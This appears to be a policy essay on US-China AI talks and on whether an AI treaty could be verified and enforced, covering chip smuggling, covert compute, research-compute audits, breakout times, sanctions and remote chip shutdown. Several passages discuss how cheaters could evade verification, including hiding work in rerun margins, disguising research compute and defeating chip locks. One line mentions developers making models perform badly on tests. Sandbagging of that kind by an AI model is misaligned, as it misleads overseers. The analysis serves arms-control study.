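American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that experts should meet. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". According to Brookings, the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. The Chinese side was not only diplomats, however, since the official statement also lists China's internet regulator and industry ministry.

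Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from the US Sandia National Laboratories, judged the talks' results modest. The governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, as *China US launch AI dialogue* notes.

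Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry formally announced the agreement, but American officials at first confirmed it only in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Expectations were low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Triolo thought officials might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

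The September summit in Washington produced written commitments from both governments. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, records an agreement to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is set for November. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), has nearly the same wording but uses "SI" instead of "AI" throughout. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese list does not mention this and still uses "AI".

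Neither text defines "incident". It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. By mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

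The gaps would matter in an incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese companies in the same way, an early warning that nobody had ordered the attack might prevent retaliation. But the written commitment doesn't require Washington to send one, and Beijing might not believe it. A warning about a large incident would be more credible if officials regularly used the same channel for small ones.

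According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit "produced no major breakthroughs". Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, nevertheless saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make relations more durable. The same contacts could help negotiators reach a future treaty, but two rivals would also want them if they planned to keep racing and only hoped to avoid a war.

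### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though this was not a commitment. Common tests would be useful for a treaty limiting models' capabilities, because governments would first need to agree on what a model can do.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026. Most of what is known about their discussion of AI comes from what each side said afterwards:

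| Subject | Where it comes from | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written statements in September | An agreement to exchange views |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written statements in September | An agreement to set one up, without defining an incident |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's written account of the November meeting | Something Xi said the two countries should do |
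| "Minimum guardrails" | A news report of the November meeting | No published details |
| Human involvement in military decisions | A television interview with Bessent in November | An oral account by one side |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but presents the AI passage as Xi's own appeal. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement on guardrails. It adds that Trump said the two leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition.

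Bessent gave the most specific account of the military agreement. He told CNBC that both presidents wanted people involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being. Xinhua's report does not mention this, and Voice of America, an American broadcaster, did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

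Even if both governments keep to Bessent's version of the agreement, a commander could still approve an attack in seconds on the advice of an AI system that nobody had time to check, and smaller operations might need no approval at all. The agreement also concerns how armies use AI, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin inside a company.

None of these steps limits training compute, chips or automated AI research, provides for inspectors or penalties, or obliges either government to slow a company down. They fall within the first stages of the rollout that Scher and colleagues propose. Competition also continued, with the United States tightening its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

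### The Senate and the next president

The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators could block an AI treaty that an American president had signed. The Senate approved the New START agreement with Russia in 2010 by 71 votes to 26. But in 1999 it rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, although opinion polls showed strong support for the ban. Opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small tests, and an AI treaty would face similar doubts.

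The United States can enter an arms agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved the 1972 freeze on missile launchers by ordinary majorities in both houses. A president can also make a political commitment alone, though a 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for an agreement that limits American weapons in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could dispute whether that law covers a cap on civilian data centres. Governments can also observe a treaty that has not been ratified. Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed a second agreement on long-range weapons in 1979, and although the Senate never voted on it, both countries broadly respected its limits until 1986.

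Informal agreements are quicker to make, but a new president can drop them just as quickly. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to report any AI training run of more than 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a successor would have to carry out most of any agreement he signed.

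Xi has no term limit, and China's legislature would probably ratify a treaty he wanted. That makes it easier for him to sign one but also to abandon it, because no independent court, parliament or press could hold him to it. Other disputes could also interfere. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen. If an AI treaty depended on regular meetings between officials, either side could damage it by cancelling them over an unrelated dispute.

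### Other countries and the United Nations

A treaty could begin with only the United States and China, since their companies build the most capable models. Poirier and Hoffman found that treaties among fewer countries tend to work better, which supports starting with two. But according to Scher and colleagues, a two-country halt would hold for only a couple of years before others caught up, and each additional competitor makes it harder to be sure that nobody will race. In the payoff example, a state that puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% must be 84% sure that nobody else will race. If it has two rivals and is 90% sure, independently, that each won't race, it can be only 81% sure that neither will.

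Countries in the chip supply chain have the most influence over whether new competitors appear. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of the memory they need, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential chipmaking machines. If these countries sold only to treaty members, outsiders would struggle to build a frontier data centre. The suppliers would lose customers, and would probably want a say in the rules and a share of the benefits in return. Countries without a chip industry have less to bargain with, but could host data centres or supply inspectors whom neither the United States nor China regards as the other's agents.

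The UN has the widest membership but little power over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on access to AI, each with the other country's support. Both are non-binding and leave out military uses. The United States has since become much more hostile to a UN role.

The UN could do more by helping governments agree on how large the risk is. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's effects and risks, along with a yearly dialogue between governments. If American and Chinese scientists on such a panel reached the same conclusion about automated AI research, each government would learn something about the danger and about what its rival was being told. Washington would not have to accept global governance, but it would have to take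 the panel's findings seriously, and companies would have to show the panel the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

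## Whether secret development could be detected

A government could break an AI treaty by lying about a data centre that inspectors know about, or by running a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) accordingly splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that declared computing power is used only as its owner says, and that nobody has a large amount of undeclared computing power. "Large" here means thousands of AI chips running for several months, so the checks would not affect hobbyists or most universities.

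Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. Sales records, satellite images and ordinary inspections could support these layers. For now, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers.

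| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and factory records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Governments already use them for export controls | They show quantities, not what the chips do |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites | In use, but weak for small sites | They observe only from outside |
| Visiting inspectors | The number and type of chips at a site | Ready once governments agree on access | Inspectors count hardware and stay away from screens |
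| Security features in chips | Which software a chip has run | Common, but not yet secure against a hostile state | The chip confirms a claim without revealing data |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether the work matches the declaration | Engineers still have to build and test most of them | Both sides guard the computers that analyse the readings |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden sites and false declarations | Could start soon | Questions are narrow and reports stay private |

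A violator would have to evade all of these methods. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of exposing a secret project, together they would have an 88% chance of exposing it, just enough to deter cheating in the harder of the two examples from Coe and Vaynman's model. But a government that controls its chip factories, power companies and police could weaken several methods at once, so the real chance of detection would be lower.

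### Checking declared data centres

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips but can't see whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. One way to check a developer's account without reading its secrets would work like this:

1. The developer keeps a log of each training run, including the code, the data and copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of every file. The fingerprint would show if anyone changed the file later, but it doesn't reveal what is in it.
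2. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random.
3. A small computing centre that both governments guard repeats those stretches and reports only whether the results match.
4. Power meters and other sensors show roughly how much work the data centre did in total. Inspectors check that the declared runs add up to that amount.

If a developer had falsified 5% of the log, checking 50 random entries would have a 92% chance of hitting at least one false one. But repeating the declared work can't show that the chips did nothing else, and power meters give only an estimate of the total work done. If that estimate could be 10% too low, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 10,000 of them, enough to exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three days.

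A rerun may not match the original exactly even if nobody has cheated, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to allow a margin of error, and a cheat could try to hide violations within that margin. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that engineers need to solve, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

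Network taps, which record the data passing between chips, could reduce the uncertainty. The thousands of chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, so a tap could reveal work missing from the log. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest would need new hardware around each chip. Both governments would also have to take the taps apart to look for hidden functions, since a tap that sent its recordings elsewhere could be used to steal a model. Power readings reveal less confidential information, though Daley has warned that AI could infer secrets even from those.

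Many chips already have security features that could help detect secret development. With secure boot, a chip starts only software that carries an approved signature. With confidential computing, it encrypts data while working on it and can produce signed evidence of which program is running. Baker and colleagues think features like these could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But China might suspect Nvidia of building a back door into its chips, and the United States would suspect Huawei of the same. Possible remedies include publishing the design of the security features and scanning finished chips to check that they match. Owners might have to replace older chips that fail this check.

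It may be easier to trust equipment that both countries have helped to design. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could work together on verification. It describes approaches of varying maturity, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. It also examines how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check. For example, the goal that a model be safe could be replaced by the checkable claim that it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. As Baker and colleagues acknowledge, confirming that claim doesn't establish that the model is safe.

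Chip companies might have a commercial reason to help with verification. If the United States could verify how a foreign customer used its chips, it might replace some blanket export bans with rules about use, and the companies could sell more chips. Enforcing such rules is also one of the few ways to test the verification equipment on a large scale before a treaty exists.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

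One way to look for secret development without new technology is to ask the people who might know about it. A treaty could protect and reward employees who report violations, and inspectors could interview staff separately and compare their answers. The questions could be narrow enough to avoid revealing most trade secrets. Intelligence agencies would keep spying on other countries' projects anyway, though they might be unwilling to reveal to other governments how they learned of a violation.

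The chance that an insider exposes a secret project depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of speaking out in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 99% for a project with 500 staff and about 39% for one with 50. But 1% may be far too high for a closed society. Soviet officials hid the true size of their biological weapons programme for well over a decade, even though it employed tens of thousands of people.

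Automation makes secret development harder to detect, because a project that uses AI agents in place of researchers needs fewer people and so has fewer potential witnesses. Scher and colleagues argued that governments could manage a research ban because only a few thousand people have the necessary skills, but their argument assumes that projects will still need those people.

Plan A expresses hope that much better lie detectors will help inspectors rule out a covert project by 2040, but no reliable lie detector exists yet. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could also abuse such devices. A state that could reliably tell when its officials and citizens were lying would have a powerful tool of repression.

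### Counting the chips

To look for hidden chips, inspectors would first compare the number made in factories with the number they can find. Sales records, which Plan A would also use, have already revealed large discrepancies. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia had located servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, went to China.

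Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses reported cases to estimate how many chips smugglers have taken into China in breach of American export controls. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, which allows for false reports and unnoticed smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

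The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. It based that guess partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. To check the result, it made a second estimate from journalists' reports of how many dealers in China were selling restricted chips and how many each sold. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. An earlier estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk was 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's range.

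Some reports use lower numbers because they count chips rather than computing power. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's count for the same years is similar, at 466,000, but many of those chips were newer models, each with more computing power than an H100. Together they would fill only one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

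A treaty inspector might still be able to find these chips, even though they are missing from American records. Selling them is legal in China, and journalists found dozens of dealers advertising them. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced supply routes using only Chinese government records, trade data and company registers, and found that some restricted chips were going to universities. The Chinese government could probably find most of the chips if it wanted to comply with a treaty. If it wanted to cheat, it would have a stock of chips whose size Washington could only guess, and Chinese-made chips would add to that stock unless inspectors also had access to China's factories.

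Chips could also report their own location. A server in a known place would send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that such a system is affordable and would produce useful leads, which inspectors could follow up in person. But it also finds that supporters have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings. An obvious shortcoming for a treaty is that a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing. A chip that never answers is suspicious, but it may only be broken or switched off.

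Electricity use is harder to hide than chips. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included, so half a million of them in one place would need about 700 megawatts, close to the output of a large power station. Satellite images would show the buildings, the power lines and the heat. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 14 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres and factories use. A violator could therefore divide a project among smaller sites, but the slower connections between them would make it harder to train a single large model. Newer chips need less power for the same work, which will gradually make this kind of monitoring less useful.

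### How much a covert project might have

Plan A predicts that officials would locate 98.5% of existing chips. It also models a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a time when the world has about 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world's computing power, less than the 1.5% that officials would have failed to find.

The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. If officials couldn't find 1.5% of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents, about three million would be missing. Many would be broken, lost or scattered among small owners, but a government that gathered a sixth of the missing chips would have its 500,000. The figures would also be compatible if one country owned about 33 million chips, a sixth of the total, and hid 1.5% of them.

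Smuggling suggests that accounting for 98.5% of the world's computing power, as Plan A expects, is optimistic but not absurd. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 3% past American controls by the end of 2025, twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. But American officials worked without China's help, whereas under the plan both governments would open their companies' records. Still, in absolute terms, smugglers have probably already moved more computing power than the covert project in the model would have.

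*Plan A* argues that a covert project would progress slowly. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing open AI research, which would give that research about 200 times the covert project's compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress in methods as proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a covert project with equal labour and a two-hundredth of the compute would discover new methods at about 9% of the open projects' speed.

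However, the covert project could copy methods as well as discover them, and Plan A would have companies publish theirs. To limit the benefit of copying, Plan A would have the open projects get most of their progress from extra computing power, which a covert project can't copy. This works only if better methods contribute much less to AI progress than extra chips do.

The same hidden chips would be more dangerous under a halt. Under Plan A, a covert project using them would compete with open projects hundreds of times larger, whose AI systems could help to detect or resist what it built. If every other large project had stopped, the covert one might be the most advanced in the world. A halt therefore needs better detection than a slowdown, even though violations of a halt would be easier to recognise.

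### What a small cluster could train

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people own up to 16 H100-equivalent chips without registering them. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and is busy half the time, 16 chips average about 8 × 10^15 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years, or in half that time if they were never idle.

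The same calculation for larger clusters shows why inspectors care about hidden sites with thousands of chips:

| H100-equivalents, half used | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | 8 months |
| 500,000 | 40 seconds | 67 minutes | 5 days |

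On these figures, a 16-chip cluster is harmless for now, but the 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's covert project could exceed the draft treaty's limit in a little over an hour. Inspectors could not catch such a short run in progress, so they would have to find the chips beforehand or traces of the run afterwards.

### How better methods weaken a limit

Algorithmic progress is the main weakness of a limit on compute. Scher and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated about six times. At that rate, a developer two years from now could do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP today. It could match DeepSeek-R1 within the draft treaty's limit after about nine months, rather than the 15 months implied by the threefold assumption.

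New evidence from Anthropic suggests that secret development would be harder to detect than outsiders have assumed. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The reporting rule that Biden introduced in 2023 started at 10^26, so it would have missed them. Kaplan also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capability.

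In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another participant concluded that a covert project would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long. According to the table, 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight months and would need no more power than an ordinary data centre.

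That goes slightly too far, for two reasons. First, Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, but not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that better methods have since cut the amount needed to match it to about 10^26. Second, the final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop a model. Companies find good methods by running many experiments, and Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A covert project with 10,000 chips could reproduce a Claude model in eight months only if it already had Anthropic's methods, either because it had stolen them or because a treaty had required companies to publish them.

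Governments could respond by lowering the limit each year. The draft treaty lets its technical director change a threshold immediately in an emergency, so the law need not be slow. The next table shows how far a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall if methods kept improving sixfold a year:

| Years after the treaty starts | What 10^24 FLOP is worth, in FLOP at the start | Limit needed to hold capability steady | Time for 16 half-used H100s to reach that limit |
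|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 1 week |

If governments left the limit on training unchanged, a legal training run after three years would be more effective than the runs behind most of 2026's Claude models. If they lowered it, unregistered clusters would soon be able to exceed it. To keep those clusters as weak as they were at the start, the number of chips someone could own without registering would have to fall from 16 to fewer than three after one year, and to less than half a chip after two. By then inspectors would have to monitor small companies, universities and private homes, as critics of a treaty fear.

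Officials would also have to know how fast methods were improving, which companies keep secret. Until Kaplan published the figures in December 2026, a regulator relying on public estimates would have overestimated the compute that models like Claude needed, and might have set the limit too high.

The decline in the last table may be too steep, because many new methods work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a design that improves efficiency by only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. If most progress is like this, a rate measured on frontier models overstates how quickly a small cluster becomes dangerous. Davidson thinks this does little to rule out an intelligence explosion inside a large company, but it would help a treaty that keeps everyone's training runs small. The benefit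 might not last, because researchers limited to small runs would look for methods that work well at that scale.

### Limiting results instead of compute

A limit on what a model can do would not weaken in the same way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A company would not go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Loss is often converted to perplexity. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options.

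A developer who finds a better method reaches the same loss with less compute, so it reaches the limit sooner. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the permitted loss and then make the model much more capable. Governments could add tests of the finished model, though developers would then have a reason to make it perform badly on them.

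Inspectors can measure a model's loss only if they know the model exists. A loss limit could replace the compute limit in declared data centres, but inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips.

### Monitoring the research itself

Slowing algorithmic progress would make a limit on computing power last longer. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, 10^24 FLOP will be as useful in about two and a half years as 10^26 is now. If a ban on research slowed the gain to 1.3-fold a year, as Scher and colleagues hope, this would take almost 18 years. How long a limit lasts therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell what researchers are doing.

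In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that inspectors track the computing power researchers use. Larsen also co-wrote Plan A. Each company would log each job's chip-hours, who or what ran it, and which model and data it used. The company would label each job as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals. In their example, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown. With a slowdown, it uses 20% and serving customers uses 51%. In the model Tadepalli uses, that cut in capabilities research would slow progress in methods by about 40% if research labour stayed the same.

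Tadepalli also gives a reason to expect a limit of this kind to work. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts the share below 50%, reasoning that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips for experiments. In the model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, so a cap on research compute would limit a company to the smaller gain.

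Dean and Larsen concede that a serious attempt to cheat would defeat simple logs. With additional audits, they think inspectors could limit the error to about 6%. If a company with a 20% research allowance disguised another 6% of its computing power as customer service, it would be doing 30% more research than the rules allowed. In the same model, that would speed up its progress by about 13%. This is tolerable under a gradual slowdown, but under a complete ban on capabilities research, 6% of a large company's chips could support a serious project.

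Classifying experiments may be harder than measuring them. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research, product improvement or capabilities research. Dean and Larsen propose a way to separate permitted from prohibited research, but companies would try to fit their work into the permitted category, and rival governments would have to agree on disputed cases. Auditors would also need to know an experiment's purpose, which the company often wants to hide.

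Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has released its own figures, and its embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. A foreign government would need a way to confirm them, such as the taps and random checks that Baker and colleagues describe.

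As AI takes over more of the research, declared research should become easier to monitor in one respect. A company can log everything an AI researcher does on its chips, whereas human researchers can have ideas without leaving any record. Inspectors could also use the logs to check whether a company was obeying a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, because the logs would record which model had done the work. This would not help them monitor a covert project, which would have the same AI researchers but keep its logs secret.

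METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing so far to a trial of research monitoring, and it suggests a way to handle secrets. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended heavily on the missing evidence. Treaty inspectors could do the same if both governments trusted them. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure how to combine it. Inspectors would have a firmer basis for an accusation if the treaty limited how many chips a company may use for research rather than how much progress it may make.

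## Whether violations could be stopped

Catching a violator achieves little if the other parties respond too late or not at all. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms control agency, made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), when negotiators were preoccupied with detecting secret nuclear tests. He argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

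If responses are weak, inspectors therefore have to detect violations more reliably. In the easier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors need about a 33% chance of catching a secret project. If the other parties respond effectively only half the time, they need about a 67% chance. In the harder example, where inspectors already need an 88% chance, even perfect detection would no longer be enough.

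### The time condition

The parties can stop a violation only if they are faster than the violator:

time to detect it + time to agree on what it means + time to act < breakout time

The table applies this condition to two cases. Most of the numbers are illustrative, but the breakout time of 15 to 50 days comes from Forethought's figures for a version of Plan A that fails in 2033.

| | Slow covert project | Intelligence explosion on declared machines |
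|---|---|---|
| Detecting it | 18 months | 2 days |
| Agreeing on what it means | 3 months | 7 days |
| Acting | 2 months | 7 days |
| **Total** | **23 months** | **16 days** |
| **Breakout time** | **5 years** | **15 to 50 days** |

The difficulty with a slow covert project is finding it. Once inspectors find it, governments have time to argue, try several responses and correct mistakes. Even if inspectors took three years to detect a five-year project, governments would have two years left to stop it.

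An intelligence explosion on declared machines is easier to notice, because inspectors are already there and a government that expels them would expose its violation. But the violator starts with enormous computing power and very capable AI, and its first steps may look like permitted research. In the example, if breakout takes 15 days, the other parties are a day too late.

Seven days is also little time to reach agreement. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives an accused government five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and they warn that even this may be too long.

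The condition is easier to meet under a halt than under a slowdown, because a violator would start with older models and have to do more of the research itself. Scher and colleagues expect AI that can automate AI research to produce superhuman systems in "months or a few years", which would leave time for some responses but not others.

### Diplomatic pressure and sanctions

Diplomacy can start at once but often works slowly. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" nuclear inspectors, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. By then Iran had kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites for 17 months. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, found few cases of restored compliance with an arms treaty without a change of regime. Diplomacy has a better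 chance when a breach is a mistake or the work of officials the government is willing to overrule.

Economic sanctions hurt more, but they usually fail. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) scored 204 outcomes of sanctions from 1914 to 2000. They rated, from 1 to 4, how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a product of 9 or more as a success, so a success could mean that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sanctioning country only partly achieved.

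| Sanctions cases | Share at least partly successful |
|---|---|
| All cases | 34% |
| Modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| Weakening a rival's military potential | 31% |
| Target had friendly relations with the sanctioning country | 46% |
| Target had hostile relations with the sanctioning country | 19% |

Even the 19% is generous to sanctions, because seven of those nine successes also involved military force or the threat of it.

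Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, or about 4% of all the cases. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the others, and that there was no evidence the target had conceded in eight. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear.

The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, whereas Hufbauer and colleagues credited them for contributing to a wider campaign. Governments enforcing an AI treaty would probably combine sanctions with other measures, so the higher figure from Hufbauer and colleagues is relevant to them. But if they hoped to avoid using force, Pape's lower figure is the better warning, though it does not cover the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues added later.

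Neither success rate accounts for how long sanctions take. In *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, Hufbauer reports that successful sanctions took 4.4 years on average. If a violator's methods improved threefold a year, the same chips would be about 125 times as effective by then. Sanctions could work against a slow project, but a fast one would finish before they had much effect.

The threat of sanctions can work sooner. Hufbauer credits threats alone with persuading South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Both relied on the United States for protection, which fits the finding that friendly countries are more likely to give in. The United States and China have much less to fear from sanctions, because each is so large that an embargo would also seriously damage the countries imposing it.

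### Cutting off chips, or switching them off

The draft treaty would already limit most chip sales to member countries. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting chips in member countries or using AI models over the internet. These restrictions would severely penalize a country that imports its chips. But AI chips last for a few years, so a violator that already had enough of them could continue, and an embargo would mainly keep small projects from growing into large ones.

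Switching off existing chips would be much faster. The draft lists remote deactivation among the methods the executive council could use when it cannot verify compliance. Scher and colleagues also discuss chips that lock without regular approval from several countries, and switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

Because the council acts by consensus, an American or Chinese violator could block a shutdown that required a vote. Plan A's "continue" messages avoid this problem. Chips would stop unless both countries kept renewing their approval, so either country could stop them by withholding it. Such a system could act within hours, which makes it one of the few responses quick enough for an intelligence explosion.

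However, a violator would have physical possession of the chips and strong reasons to defeat the locks. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably contains flaws that owners could exploit. Until the technology improves, they would rely on inspectors at the site or keep the chips switched off. Governments would also worry that a rival could switch off their AI during a trade dispute, or that hackers could gain control of the off switch.

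### Sabotage

Sabotage can lengthen the violator's breakout time, giving slower responses time to work. But intelligence agencies would have to break into networks or recruit insiders before a crisis began, and supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assume they will. Repeated sabotage could delay a slow project by months, but if an intelligence explosion took only weeks, the attackers might get just one attempt, against AI systems that could be very good at finding intruders.

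### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used new Iraqi sources in a 2011 study, concluded that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route to a bomb but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the attack can reply that Iraq still had none when a coalition defeated it in 1991, but that outcome depended on a war fought for another reason.

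The attack on Syria was more successful. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped build in Syria's eastern desert. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor. It had relied on one site and a foreign supplier, so it had little to fall back on, and a civil war began less than four years later.

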